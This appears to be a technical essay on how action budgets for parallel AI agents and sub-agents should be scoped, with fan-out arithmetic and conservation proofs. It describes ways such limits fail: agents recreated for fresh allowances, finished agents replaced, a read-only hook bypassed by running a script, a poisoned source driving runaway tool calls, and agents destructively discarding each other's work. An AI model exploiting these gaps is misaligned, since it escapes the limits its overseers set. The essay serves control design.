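# Action budgets across parallel AI agents and sub-agents: what the limit should attach to

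## What an action budget is, and how parallel agents multiply it

An action budget limits how many times an AI agent may take some action, or how much those actions may cost in total, before it must stop or get a person's approval for more. An AI agent here is a language model that works through a task by repeatedly choosing a step, carrying it out with a tool such as a command line or a database connection, and using the result to choose the next step. People put budgets on agents for much the same reason that a company puts a spending limit on an employee's purchasing card. Most of the spending will be fine, and the limit caps the loss when it isn't. A budget is fairly simple to apply to one agent, but it gets harder once that agent can start others, because someone then has to decide whose budget each action counts against.

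Suppose an engineer on a billing team asks an agent to correct badly formatted addresses in the customer database. She allows it 20 production writes, meaning 20 changes to the live database. The agent may also start helper agents if the job turns out to be large.

### Who is acting, and for whom

"The agent" in that example could mean a definition or an instance. An agent's definition specifies its name, instructions and tools. An instance is one running copy, and many can run from the same definition at once. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a definition is a short text file, and each invocation creates a new instance, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. So if the engineer writes "20 production writes" into the file, she still hasn't specified whether the instances share those 20 writes. If the software starts a new counter for each instance, each one can make 20.

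A sub-agent is a helper that an agent starts to do part of its task, and it may be able to start sub-agents of its own. The agent that first received the task and everything started directly or indirectly on its behalf form a task tree. A Claude Code sub-agent normally begins with an empty conversation and a handover message written by its parent, so it has no record of what the parent has already done. If the limit of 20 writes appears only in the engineer's original request, it reaches the sub-agent only if the parent repeats it. The exception is what Anthropic calls a fork, a sub-agent that inherits the parent's whole conversation. That doesn't obviously help, since five forks would each have the same sentence about 20 writes, with nothing in it to show that the limit covers all of them together. A reliable count has to be kept outside the agents' conversations.

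The engineer is the principal, meaning the person, team or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. One principal can have several task trees running at once. She might have a second agent work on duplicate invoices while the first works on addresses. The agents are unlikely to log in to the database under her name. They may well use a service account, which is a login that belongs to software, and her colleagues' agents may use the same one. The database's log would then show many writes by one account, but not which task or person was behind each. The fleet is all the agent instances that the company runs, whatever their task or principal.

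### Budgets, rates and caps on running agents

Three kinds of limit can carry the number 20, and they protect against different things.

A budget runs out. After 20 writes the agent has none left, whether it took a minute or a month to make them.

A rate limit restricts how much an agent may do per unit of time, and it refills. With a limit of twenty writes an hour, an agent that never pauses can still make 480 in a day. The usage limits on Claude subscriptions are rate limits. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* mentions a session limit and a weekly one, and sub-agents' requests count towards the same limits as the main conversation. Running more sub-agents therefore uses up the allowance sooner, but it renews the following week. A rate limit gives people time to notice a problem, but the total keeps growing if nobody is checking.

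A concurrency cap limits how many agents run at once but not what they do. By default, Claude Code won't start another sub-agent while 20 are running in a session, but Anthropic sets no limit on the total number a session may start. If each sub-agent may make 20 writes, 20 of them can make 400. If ten groups of 20 run one after another over an afternoon, they can make 4,000 writes without more than 20 ever running at once.

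### What counts as one unit

The size of some units is known before the agent acts, as with an email, a payment of a stated amount or a change to one database row. If the limit is 20 row changes, for example, the software that passes the agent's requests to the database can refuse the next request once its counter reaches 20, so nothing needs correcting afterwards.

Tokens and dollars work differently. A token is a fragment of text, often a few characters long, and language model providers commonly charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. Nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model has finished it, so any check made before the call has to rely on an estimate. The difference matters because much of the practical experience with agent budgets concerns tokens and money, while the engineer is worried about damage to a table. Spending slightly too much on a long answer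 is usually tolerable, but making one deletion too many may not be.

The line between the two kinds of unit depends partly on how one defines an action. A single database command can delete every customer who has not ordered since 2019, which could be three rows or three million. A budget that counts commands uses one unit either way. Counting rows gives much better protection, but the number of rows may be unknown until the database reports it, unless someone runs a counting query first. The same problem arises with an email to a mailing list, or a script that an agent writes and runs in one step. Below, one write means a change to one row.

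### The multiplication

Let *c* be the cap on each agent and *N* the number of agents that take part in the task from start to finish. If agent *i* makes $s_i$ writes, then every $s_i$ is at most *c*, and so

$$s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_N \le N \times c.$$

The total reaches *N* × *c* when every agent uses its full allowance. A per-agent cap doesn't prevent this, because each counter counts only its own agent's actions.

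In a task tree, *N* can grow quickly. Suppose that every agent starts *b* others, down to a depth of *d* layers below the original agent. The top of the tree holds one agent, the layer below it *b*, the next *b*², and so on:

$$N = 1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1} \quad \text{for } b > 1.$$

In the address example, suppose the original agent divides the customer table into five regions and starts a helper for each. Each helper then divides its region into five districts and starts a helper for each of those. Here *b* = 5 and *d* = 2, which gives 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 agents. With 20 writes each, they can make 620 writes in total. The engineer approved 20, but an auditor checking any one agent's log would find that the agent had kept to the rule.

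| Helpers started by each agent (*b*) | Layers below the original agent (*d*) | Agents (*N*) | Possible writes at 20 each |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 120 |
| 5 | 2 | 31 | 620 |
| 5 | 3 | 156 | 3,120 |
| 10 | 2 | 111 | 2,220 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,111 | 22,220 |

The 25 agents in the lowest layer account for 500 of the 620 possible writes, and the original agent started none of those agents itself. A third layer would multiply the total by about five again, and Claude Code allows up to three layers by default.

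*N* counts every agent that ever takes part, including those that have finished, so a concurrency cap doesn't help the engineer. Her tree has 30 sub-agents. Under a cap of 20, the five regional helpers could start 15 of the district helpers at first and the other ten as those finished. The job would take longer, and the ceiling would still be 620.

That figure is a worst case. On a real address job, many of the helpers would probably make only a handful of writes, or none because they only search. But a low average is limited reassurance, because the helpers run from the same definition or similar instructions, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the original agent passes on a wrong rule about postcodes, all five regions get it, and the agents applying it are the most likely to use up their allowances.

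### How wide fan-out is in 2026

Fan-out, which means splitting one task among several agents that run at the same time, is now an ordinary product feature. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes a Claude Code command that splits a large code change among 5 to 30 sub-agents, each of which opens its own pull request (a proposal to merge a change into a shared codebase). One instruction from one person therefore produces up to 30 counted actions that other people may have to deal with. Claude Code also offers dynamic workflows, in which the model writes a script that starts and coordinates sub-agents. Anthropic puts their scale at dozens to hundreds of agents per run. At 20 writes per agent, a run of 200 agents could make 4,000 writes.

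Jarred Sumner used these workflows to rewrite Bun, a program for running JavaScript code that he created and Anthropic acquired in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he had Claude translate the codebase, over half a million lines, into Rust. He used about 50 workflows over 11 days. They did not all run at once, but at one stage 64 Claude instances, in four groups of 16, were translating files in parallel.

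The project produced 6,502 commits, or recorded sets of changes to the code. A budget of 20 commits would have run out 325 times. In the busiest hour, the agents made 695 commits, so a person approving each further batch of 20 would have faced a request roughly every 100 seconds. Sumner instead spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and having Claude edit them when something went wrong. That approach is reasonable for commits, which one can generally undo, but it would be worse for writes to a customer database.

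The same project also had a failure that no limit on the number of actions would have caught. About two minutes into the full translation, one instance ran a command that sets aside unfinished changes in the shared working copy. Another ran the command that restores them, and then an instance ran one that discards uncommitted changes. The agents were disrupting each other's work after three commands, well within any plausible action budget. Some problems with parallel agents come from this kind of interference rather than from how much the agents do. Sumner had the workflow's instructions changed to forbid such commands.

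The numbers are larger again across a whole organisation. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any given time in August on its most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the same figure. This is the company's own count, and neither report says how many tasks or people were behind those agents, so we can't tell how large a typical task tree is. Still, a cap of 20 writes per agent would allow 30,000 agents running at once to make 600,000 writes, not counting writes by any agents that replaced them.

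Raj also reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If the number of running agents stayed at 30,000 all month, each averaged at least 1,000 decisions a day. This rough estimate suggests that a budget of 20 would stop an agent's work within half an hour if it covered everything the agent does, so it makes sense only for a narrow class of consequential actions.

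Engineers who supervise agents by reading their output run far fewer agents at once. Anthropic suggests in its training material for them that they start with two or three parallel sessions and add more only while review keeps up, since the practical ceiling is what one person can review properly. Someone with three sessions can perhaps keep a running total of actions in her head. With 31 agents, let alone 64, she needs software to keep the total, and the software needs a rule for which actions to add together.

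For the billing engineer, the question is what the limit of 20 writes attaches to. If it attaches to the single agent, every instance may make 20 writes. If it attaches to the task, the original agent and all its direct and indirect helpers share 20 writes. If it attaches to the principal, it covers every task that agents carry out on the authority of the engineer or her team, or through the account they log in with. If it attaches to the fleet, one limit, presumably much larger than 20, covers everything the company's agents do.

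## First view: give each agent its own limit

The simplest way to apply the billing engineer's limit is to give each agent its own counter and allow it 20 writes. The software that runs the agent checks the counter before each write and blocks the write if the count has reached 20. A tree of 31 agents can still make 620 writes under this rule, but some developers of agent software chose separate limits on purpose, for good reasons.

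### What separate limits do well

A counter that belongs to one agent is easy to implement correctly. Only that agent changes it, so two agents can't both see one write left and both take it. The check needs no connection to a central server, and it keeps working even if every other agent in the tree has crashed.

Separate limits also stop one faulty agent from using up the other agents' allowance. *Recipe — Research with sub-agents*, a guide for users of the JavaScript framework Warlock.js, describes a market-research assistant that compares three database products. A planner breaks the goal into steps and starts one research sub-agent for each product, and then another agent writes the comparison. Each research sub-agent may use 8,000 tokens or $0.05, whichever it reaches first. The guide argues that under a single budget for the whole run, one sub-agent could use up the whole budget before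 the others had started. With separate budgets, a sub-agent stuck in a loop of web searches uses up only its own.

Giving each agent its own limit protects the other agents' allowances, but it doesn't guarantee that those agents will run. In the main version of the recipe, the planner runs its steps in order and stops at the first failure. If the second research sub-agent hits its limit, the planner skips the third, which never uses its 8,000 tokens, and the comparison. Developers who want the other sub-agents to continue can start all three in parallel from their own code and leave out the results of any that exceed their limits.

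The best argument for separate limits is probably that they show which agent caused an overrun. When a sub-agent crosses its limit, Warlock.js records a budget error on that sub-agent's step, next to the number of tokens it used. With one shared counter, the agent that is refused may just be the last to make a request, while the one that used most of the budget finished earlier without any error. In the address example, suppose the helper for one region misreads a rule and makes 20 bad writes, while the other four make three or four each. Under separate limits, the engineer gets one alarm, from the helper that misread the rule.

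A limit on each agent can also help against an attacker who tries to keep an agent busy. SC Media describes a simulation by Forcepoint, a security company, in which a research agent consulted a poisoned source that kept returning more "related topics" to look up. Without limits of its own, the agent continued until it reached the demonstration's ceiling of 500 tool calls, at a simulated cost of $10. Forcepoint then gave the agent a call budget, a limit on recursion depth and a "circuit breaker" that stops a run when it detects excessive fan-out. With these limits, the agent made one call, for $0.02.

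That comparison doesn't tell us much about budgets alone, since Forcepoint switched on all three controls together. It also used a simulated lookup instead of a live website, and it hasn't seen the attack in the wild. The mechanism is still plausible, because an agent told to follow up related items has no reason to stop while the source keeps supplying them, and a counter would stop it.

### A registered name or a running copy

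Two products can both advertise a limit "per agent" and mean quite different things by it.

Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets* describes a gateway, which is software through which an organisation's agents send their calls to language models. An administrator sets a default dollar budget per day, week or month, and the gateway applies it to each agent separately. If the default is $50 a day, each agent can spend $50 a day, and one agent reaching its cap doesn't affect the others. Because the budget resets at the start of each period, it is in effect a rate limit with a long window.

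In Redpanda, an agent is a register entry with its own name. If someone gives an agent an individual budget, deletes the agent and creates another under the same name, the new one continues the old count. Deleting and recreating the budget doesn't reset the count either, as long as the default budget exists. Redpanda evidently anticipated that people might try to get a fresh allowance this way.

Redpanda's explanation of budgets doesn't cover several simultaneous runs of the same agent. But the gateway compares each agent's limit with the spending recorded under that agent's name, so 30 runs under one name would presumably all draw on the same $50. If so, all the runs of one definition share a limit, which loses some of the advantages above. One runaway run could spend the money the other 29 needed, and administrators could trace the overrun only to the definition. Redpanda lets administrators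 look up spending by agent "instance", but it uses that word for an agent created in the register at a particular time. The identifier distinguishes an old agent from a new one with the same name, but doesn't distinguish between runs.

Redpanda's check also depends on a central count, so giving each agent its own budget there doesn't avoid that dependence. The gateway has to read the recorded spending on each request, and if it can't, it lets the request through.

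Every time a program starts a sub-agent, Warlock.js builds a new agent with an empty conversation and a counter at zero, runs one task and discards the agent. Sub-agents share neither conversation nor count, even if they have the same name. Recreating an agent therefore gives it a new allowance, whereas Redpanda would continue the old count. Warlock.js applies the first view without exception, so the total allowance is the limit multiplied by the number of sub-agents started.

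Claude Code also lets a developer limit a single sub-agent, although the limit counts turns, or rounds of work, rather than money. The developer can set the maximum in the sub-agent's definition. According to Anthropic, when a sub-agent reaches it, Claude Code returns the unfinished work marked as partial, and Claude can resume the sub-agent. The agent that delegated the task can therefore continue it without asking a person. That may be fine for a long search, but it would be a weak limit on production writes, where the point of stopping is to let the engineer decide whether to continue.

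If she wanted to count writes in Claude Code, she could use a hook, a script that runs before each tool call and can block it. She could put the hook in the address helper's definition so that it runs only while such a helper is active. That still doesn't settle what "agent" means. All the helpers share 20 writes if the script keeps its count in one file, but each gets 20 if it opens a new file for each helper. The line in the definition that calls the script could be the same either way, so someone would have to read the script to know which limit applied.

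### Small amounts that add up

The main objection to separate limits is that the combined limit grows with the number of agents. In August, OWASP (2026), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published a Top 10 for LLM Applications that includes a related risk, "unbounded consumption", meaning applications without proper controls on the resources they use. It rose from tenth to sixth place in this edition.

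OWASP, quoted by SC Media, describes a session whose cost per turn climbs from roughly $0.001 on the first turn to about $0.50 by the hundredth, because the agent reprocesses the growing conversation each time. Each request stays within budget, so none triggers a rate limit, but many concurrent or long-lived sessions together cost hundreds of dollars. If the cost per turn rises linearly, a 100-turn session costs about $25, and a dozen such sessions cost about $300.

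A budget for each agent is better than the single-request limits that OWASP's remark is about, because it adds up spending across requests. A limit of $5 per session would therefore cut the long sessions short. But it doesn't limit the number of sessions, so 60 of them could still cost $300 in total without any one exceeding its limit.

This carries over only partly to counted actions. The rising price per turn has no equivalent, because a write on the hundredth turn changes one row, just as it does on the first. But actions still add up across agents, as they did for the engineer's 31 agents.

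Forcepoint's scenario also gets worse if the agent under attack can delegate. Suppose it hands each "related topic" to a new sub-agent. Each sub-agent might make only two or three calls, far below any sensible limit. But the parent creates more sub-agents as the poisoned source adds topics, so the attack can continue without any one agent exceeding its limit.

### Capping the number of agents as well

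The natural reply is to limit the number of agents too, which caps the total number of actions. The engineer can choose both limits.

Warlock.js does this in the planner version of its recipe. The plan may contain at most six steps, and each step starts at most one sub-agent. Even if the planner used all six steps for research, those sub-agents could spend only about 48,000 tokens, or $0.30. The figures are approximate because Warlock.js checks the budget between calls to the model, so one large call can take a sub-agent past its limit. If Warlock.js has no price for the model, only the token limit works. The parallel version has no six-step cap and starts one sub-agent for each item in the list that the developer's code works through.

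Ravi's *Supervision & Budgets*, part of the documentation for a framework that runs groups of agents, describes a more general design. It limits the number of agents separately from what each agent may use. An "execution budget" limits one agent's tokens, cost, turns and running time. A "spawn budget" is a single limit on the number of agents in the whole task tree, 50 by default, shared by every agent in it. If one branch has started 40 agents, only ten remain for the other branches. Ravi sets no limit on depth because the spawn budget covers both deep and wide trees.

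A headcount of 50 limits how many agents can run at once, not how many can ever start, so giving each agent 20 writes doesn't cap the total at 1,000. When Ravi's orchestrator delegates a task, it claims a place in the headcount, starts the sub-agent, waits for it to reply, fail or run out of time, and then gives the place back. A fifty-first agent can start as soon as one of the first 50 has finished. Ravi describes a tree with a headcount of ten as able to spawn at most ten agents, but because places are returned, that limit holds only at any one moment. Ravi can also pause a low-priority agent to make room for an important one, so the number of agents in existence, including paused ones, may exceed the headcount even at one moment.

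Coding agents work similarly. OpenAI's *Subagents* lists the defaults for Codex, the company's coding agent, as six open threads (a thread is one agent's run) and a depth of one, which means the original agent can start sub-agents but they can't start their own. OpenAI warns that raising the depth can turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated fan-out. The thread cap would still apply, but it wouldn't remove the cost of deeper recursion.

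Codex can still start many agents at a depth of one. An experimental feature reads a spreadsheet and starts one sub-agent for each row. If the billing engineer gave it 1,000 customers and allowed each sub-agent 20 writes, the job could make 20,000 writes, even with no more than six sub-agents open at a time.

The user also may not be the one who decides how many agents start. Codex originally started sub-agents only on explicit request. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the June release added a "proactive" mode, in which Codex may start them whenever it judges that delegation would help. The caps on threads and depth still apply in that mode, and they matter more because sub-agents no longer require a request.

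Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents* reports that Claude Code's sub-agents couldn't start others until June 2026, when a new version allowed five levels. The default has since come down to three. Claude Code enforces the limit by not giving sub-agents at the lowest permitted level the tool for starting others. If a sub-agent at that level is a fork, the tool stays on its list but returns an error.

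A depth limit fits the first view well because an agent needs to know only its own level, not how many others are running. But it doesn't limit how many children each agent can have. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, that open-source agent allows nesting through depth five by default, with up to five active children for each agent session. Because the child limit applies to each session, it multiplies in the same way as the writes. If every session used all five places, one tree could hold 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 agents at once, unless some other limit or the hardware prevented it. At 20 writes each, that is 78,120 writes.

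### Six at a time is not six in total

The caps in Ravi, Codex and OpenClaw limit how many agents can be open or active at once. They help keep a computer responsive and slow a runaway tree of agents, but like Claude Code's cap of 20, they don't limit the total.

By default, Codex allows six sub-agents to run at once. If each makes 20 writes in five minutes, finishes, and is immediately replaced by another that does the same, together they make 120 writes every five minutes, or 1,440 an hour. No sub-agent has exceeded its own limit, and no more than six have run at once.

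| Rule, with 20 writes per agent | After 5 minutes | After 1 hour | After 8 hours |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| At most 6 agents at once | 120 | 1,440 | 11,520 |
| At most 6 at once and 50 in total | 120 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| At most 6 agents in total | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Lowering the limit on each agent doesn't help much here. Let *C* be the number of agents at once, *c* the limit for each and *w* the number of writes that an agent makes per minute. An agent then lasts *c*/*w* minutes before it runs out, so the rate for the whole group is

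$$\frac{C \times c}{c/w} = C \times w.$$

The limit *c* cancels out. Six agents each making four writes a minute make 24 writes a minute, or 1,440 an hour, whether the limit is 20 writes per agent or ten. With a limit of ten, each agent runs out in half the time and the parent starts twice as many. In practice, starting an agent takes time, so smaller limits would slow the work slightly, but that incidental delay is not a reliable safeguard.

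This depends on someone or something replacing the agents that finish. A parent that receives half-finished work has an obvious reason to start another helper, particularly if it was told to correct all the addresses, and it may do so without trying to get round the limit. In the spreadsheet feature, replacing agents is how the job normally runs. At this pace, the 1,000 customers above would take about 14 hours.

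The engineer therefore needs a cap on the total number of agents ever started, which is harder to combine with purely local counters. The software must check a count for the whole tree before any agent starts a helper, and that count must not go down when a helper finishes. Ravi already has a shared headcount, but it now frees a place when a helper finishes, and it would have to stop doing so. Checks of the shared count would at least be infrequent. If each agent makes up to 20 writes, the software may need only one such check for every 20 writes, and it can check the writes themselves locally.

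Per-agent limits can also cap the total number of agents without a shared count. If each agent may start at most *b* others over its lifetime, and the depth limit is *d*, the formula for the size of a tree gives a firm maximum. Each agent can check both limits by itself. However, the maximum is usually far above the number of agents any job needs.

### What a guaranteed total costs

Suppose the engineer does have a firm cap of *N* agents, and she wants the total to stay within *B* writes whatever happens. If all the agents get the same limit, it can't be more than

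$$c = \frac{B}{N}.$$

With 20 writes and at most ten agents, each agent may make two. The guarantee holds, but much of the budget will probably go unused. If only three agents ever start, they can make six writes between them, and the other 14 can't be used. Or all ten might run and find eight bad addresses in one region and none anywhere else. The agent for that region has to stop after two corrections and ask the engineer for approval, even though the job has used only a tenth of the writes she allowed. The other 18 are reserved for agents that have nothing to correct.

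Dividing the budget equally stops working in larger trees. Twenty writes divided among 31 agents is less than one each, so the largest whole-number limit they could all have is zero. Ravi's default headcount of 50 would give the same result.

Money is easier to split because it divides more finely. A budget of $20 split among 50 agents gives each of them 40 cents, which is eight times what the Warlock.js recipe allows a research sub-agent. Equal shares may be acceptable for many small research tasks of about the same size. They work badly for production writes, because the budget is a small whole number and most agents won't need any of it.

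It helps if the engineer gives write access to fewer agents, because *N* then has to count only those that can write. If 26 of her 31 agents only search for bad addresses and the other five make the corrections, each of the five can have four writes. Anthropic's documentation includes an example of such a read-only helper, with a hook that rejects any database command containing words such as INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE. The hook checks only the command's text, so an agent could still run a script file that contained one of those statements. A database login without write permission would be safer.

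She could also decide that a strict guarantee isn't worth the waste, and give ten agents five writes each, expecting most to use one or two. The total could then reach 50 writes in the worst case, though on an ordinary day it might well stay under 20. But agents with the same instructions are likely to go wrong together, so the worst case is more likely than you would guess from an ordinary day's total.

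## Second view: one limit for the whole task

If the billing engineer attaches her limit of 20 writes to the address job itself, all the agents in the task tree share it. They can make at most 20 writes in total, whether there are 31 agents or 300. She doesn't have to guess how many helpers will start, and no part of the budget sits unused with a helper that found nothing to correct.

### One pool for a run

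Docker's *Budget*, part of the documentation for its agent software, defends this rule with a familiar argument. If each sub-agent had a separate allowance, a run could spend the maximum *N* times over by starting *N* sub-agents, so the limit would fail on the jobs that most need one.

Docker offers two kinds of budget, which a developer can combine. A run-wide budget covers every agent in the run, including sub-agents. A named budget is a single pool shared by all the agents whose configuration lists its name. In one example, a root agent and a researcher both list a budget called "shell-work", which sets a combined limit of $0.03 and 8,000 tokens on what they spend and use. The researcher also lists a budget of one minute's working time, which the root agent doesn't share. To give two agents separate allowances, a developer assigns them budgets with different names.

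Crossing any limit, whether run-wide or named, ends the whole run. The software then prints a message with the setting that stopped the run and the amounts, such as $0.0312 used of $0.0300. It checks between turns, so the last turn can go slightly over. It doesn't offer to continue, and someone has to edit the configuration to raise the limit. This is stricter than what the billing engineer had in mind, since she wanted the agent to ask her before the twenty-first write, but it prevents people from getting into the habit of clicking "continue".

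With a common pool, one bad helper can end all the agents' work, which is the reason the Warlock.js guide gives for separate limits. Named budgets don't fully solve this. If the researcher uses up its minute, the run stops for the root agent too, even though the root agent used none of that minute.

Docker displays each agent's cost separately even when the agents share a budget, so software can count by agent and limit by task. This weakens the other argument for separate limits, that they show which agent caused an overrun. But with only a shared limit, the engineer loses an early warning. If the pool is 20 writes, a helper that misreads a rule can make 20 bad ones before anything stops it, whereas a cap of eight per helper would stop it at eight, so she could reasonably want both limits.

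Docker's budgets cover money, tokens and working time, so she couldn't use one to allow 20 production writes. The same design would work for writes, though, and a pool of one-row writes would be easier to enforce exactly than a pool of tokens. Parallel agents can use up a shared pool quickly. The software adds up the time each agent spends on its turns, so five agents working side by side for two minutes should use ten minutes of the working-time budget.

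### Why the total holds

A task limit doesn't require all agents to draw on one counter. A parent can instead give each helper a share of its own budget, as long as it gives up what it hands out. The rule is called conservation: an agent's own spending plus the budgets it hands out may not exceed its own budget. For an agent *A* with budget $B_A$ that spends $s_A$ itself, this means

$$s_A + \sum_{C} B_C \le B_A,$$

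where *C* runs over the helpers that *A* starts.

If every agent obeys this rule, the root's budget limits the whole tree. To see why, let $T_A$ be everything spent by *A* and by all the agents below it. The claim is that $T_A \le B_A$ for every agent, and the proof works upwards from the bottom of the tree. An agent without helpers spends only $s_A$, which the rule keeps within $B_A$. Now take an agent with helpers, and suppose the claim already holds for each of them, so that $T_C \le B_C$. Then

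$$T_A = s_A + \sum_{C} T_C \le s_A + \sum_{C} B_C \le B_A.$$

Repeating this step layer by layer reaches the root, whose total includes every agent in the task. The number of agents doesn't appear in the result.

Suppose the engineer looks at the size of the customer table and raises her limit to 60 writes. The root agent keeps 10 and gives three regional helpers 20, 20 and 10, which uses up all 60. One of the helpers with 20 writes then keeps eight and starts three helpers of its own with four each. That branch now has four agents instead of one, but it still can't make more than 20 writes. If the root agent discovers a fourth region, it has to give a new helper some of its own 10 writes or ask the engineer for more.

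The proof applies only if the software refuses any handover that would break the inequality and stops each agent once it has used up the part of the budget it kept. Putting these rules in the agents' instructions does not enforce them.

The inequality counts a budget as used once a parent hands it to a helper, even if the helper spends very little of it. When helpers run one after another, the parent can safely recover what each one leaves unspent. shekel's *Nested Budgets*, which documents a Python library for limiting agents' spending, gives the example of a workflow that has spent $7 of its $10. A stage that requests $5 gets only the remaining $3. When a stage finishes, the library charges the parent only for what the stage spent, so a stage with a $2 limit that used $1.50 leaves $0.50 for later work.

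shekel makes this safe by locking the parent's budget while a stage is running, so parent and child can't both spend the same dollar. Tasks that run concurrently get isolated budget contexts instead. This keeps them from interfering with each other, but it also means that the lock doesn't appear to give three parallel helpers a common total.

### What a test of conservation measured

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, January 2026) builds a formal framework around conservation. Its motivating case is a research system in which two of four agents got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. That system had no limits of any kind, so a limit on each agent would also have helped.

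In the framework, a contract specifies an agent's task, its tools, how long it may run and how much of each resource it may use. An agent that delegates must write contracts for its helpers, and the helpers' limits may not add up to more than its own. This cap applies to each resource separately, so an agent can't trade spare web searches for tokens.

Ye and Tan tested conservation with three agents that worked in sequence. The first researched a topic, the second analysed the material and the third wrote a report. They ran the agents on 50 topics from fields such as science, business and health, once with limits and once without. In the limited runs, the three agents shared 100,000 tokens, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. They report no violations of conservation in the 50 limited runs.

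A violation here means that the shares add up to more than the total, which the software checks when it hands them out. Zero violations therefore shows that the check works, but not that the agents stayed within their shares. In one trial, an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. If the other two agents had used the remaining 60,000, the three would have spent 116,000 tokens without a violation in this sense.

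The overrun happened because the software can't count a model call's tokens until the call returns. Ye and Tan acknowledge this, and they class their enforcement as approximate for cost limits but full for limits on outside calls. The six web searches are therefore a better comparison for the billing engineer than the 100,000 tokens.

The test also never had two agents spending at the same time. Ye and Tan say that conservation applies to parallel work too, and the proof above doesn't depend on the order in which agents act. But a program that counts correctly for one agent at a time may make mistakes when several report at once, and a test that runs three agents in sequence can't reveal them.

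Limits might have made the reports worse, but the main difference was that the variance in their quality was 26.7 times lower with limits. Most of that difference came from one unlimited run that failed badly. Without that run, the variance was only 1.4 times lower.

### Checking the plan before it runs

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, May 2026) moved the check earlier. Its code-writing system first plans which agents will run and who delegates to whom, then tests the conservation inequality at every parent before calling any language model. If any parent hands out too much budget, the plan never starts. The test goes through the plan once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of agents and links.

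A budget in this system consists of six numbers, which limit an agent's iterations, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handovers. Tool calls are close to the kind of counted action that the billing engineer cares about. In the worked example, an orchestrator (an agent that divides up the work) delegates to a researcher, a coder and a tester:

| Resource | Orchestrator's budget | Handed to the three helpers | Left for the orchestrator |
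| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Iterations | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tool calls | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Tokens | 500,000 | 160,000 | 340,000 |
| Seconds | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| Retries | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Handovers | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The plan passes, but the orchestrator can't make any tool calls of its own without breaking the limit. The formal definition in Talluri and colleagues correctly includes the parent's own use, but a shorter statement of the theorem beside the worked example leaves it out. Under the shorter version, the helpers could make their 100 calls and the orchestrator could make a 101st.

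Talluri and colleagues contrast their check with Agent Contracts, which they say enforces conservation only after agents have consumed resources. That seems a little unfair, since Ye and Tan's orchestrator checks the shares when it delegates, before the helper has spent anything. The real benefit of an advance check is finding a faulty handover deep in the plan before the agents above it have spent money getting there. This works only if the plan is complete. If a helper decides halfway through to start another helper, the software has to check again then, as in Agent Contracts.

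The proof in Talluri and colleagues also depends on three assumptions: that every tool call uses a fixed, known amount of the budget, that every search of the codebase ends within a fixed depth, and that an agent chooses among finitely many actions at each step. The first is the hardest to satisfy. When the amount varies, as with the tokens in a model's answer, the theorem guarantees only that *expected* use stays within the budget. If the engineer's limit of 60 writes held only on average, a single run could still exceed it. But a write to one row always counts as exactly one write, so the stronger guarantee suits her case better than it suits tokens.

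The measurements are fairly limited. Talluri and colleagues ran five multi-step coding pipelines in a simplified test environment and report that all five finished correctly, using an average of about 6,000 tokens each. They deliberately caused a timeout in one pipeline and an error in another, and the agents recovered from both. Each retry drew on what remained of the parent's budget, so a failed agent didn't get a new allowance. Updating the count during a run took 0.65 microseconds, which doesn't include the time for the advance check.

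Their system also lets only read-only agents, such as researchers and reviewers, run in parallel. The same rule would make the billing engineer's writes much easier to count, but her regional helpers would have to take turns.

### Why a smaller limit for each child isn't enough

Security engineers have a well-established rule for delegation, called attenuation. An agent may pass on only permissions that are equal to its own or narrower. Applying this rule to budgets does not guarantee that the total is safe.

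Attenuation works for permissions because using a permission doesn't use it up. If the root agent may edit customer records and lets its three children edit only the address field, the children can't change a payment detail even by working together. But each write uses up part of a budget, and attenuation only checks each child's limit against its parent's, without adding the children's limits together. Under a root limit of 60 writes, it allows each of the three children a limit of 50, so together they can make 150 writes.

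Making the limits shrink at each step doesn't repair this. Suppose each child gets a fraction *f* of its parent's limit and every agent starts *b* children. The layer *k* steps below the root then has $b^k$ agents with a limit of $60f^k$ each, so together they may make

$$b^k \times 60f^k = 60(bf)^k$$

writes. This grows from layer to layer whenever *bf* is greater than one. If each child gets 70% of its parent's limit, two children are already enough to exceed the root's 60, since they may make 42 writes each.

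| Rule, with a root limit of 60 writes | Limits of the three children | Most writes by the three children |
| :--- | :--- | ---: |
| Each child's limit is no higher than the root's | 50, 50, 50 | 150 |
| Each child gets 70% of the root's limit | 42, 42, 42 | 126 |
| Conservation, with 10 kept by the root | 20, 20, 10 | 50 |
| Each child may make 50, and every write also counts towards the root's 60 | 50, 50, 50 | 60 |

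The last row shows that overlapping limits are safe as long as the software also keeps a count for the whole tree. They can be useful because one region may need 50 corrections while the others need almost none, and nobody knows in advance which region it will be.

### Whether siblings share a counter

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, August 2026) presents a system that limits delegated authority and checks each request outside the model. The system sets six ceilings for a session, including ceilings on irreversible effects, computing cost and "blast radius", a score for the damage an agent's actions could do. The ceilings may only go down as authority passes from agent to agent. By default, a sub-agent's blast-radius ceiling is 70% of its parent's.

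Muruaga proves that a child agent can never reach more than the parent that delegated to it. The child's ceiling is no higher than the parent's, and the parent's past consumption counts against it from the start, so the child has no more budget left than the parent. The argument is sound, but it covers a chain in which a person delegates to an orchestrator, the orchestrator to one sub-agent, and so on. It compares each agent with the one directly above it and does not cover two children of the same parent together.

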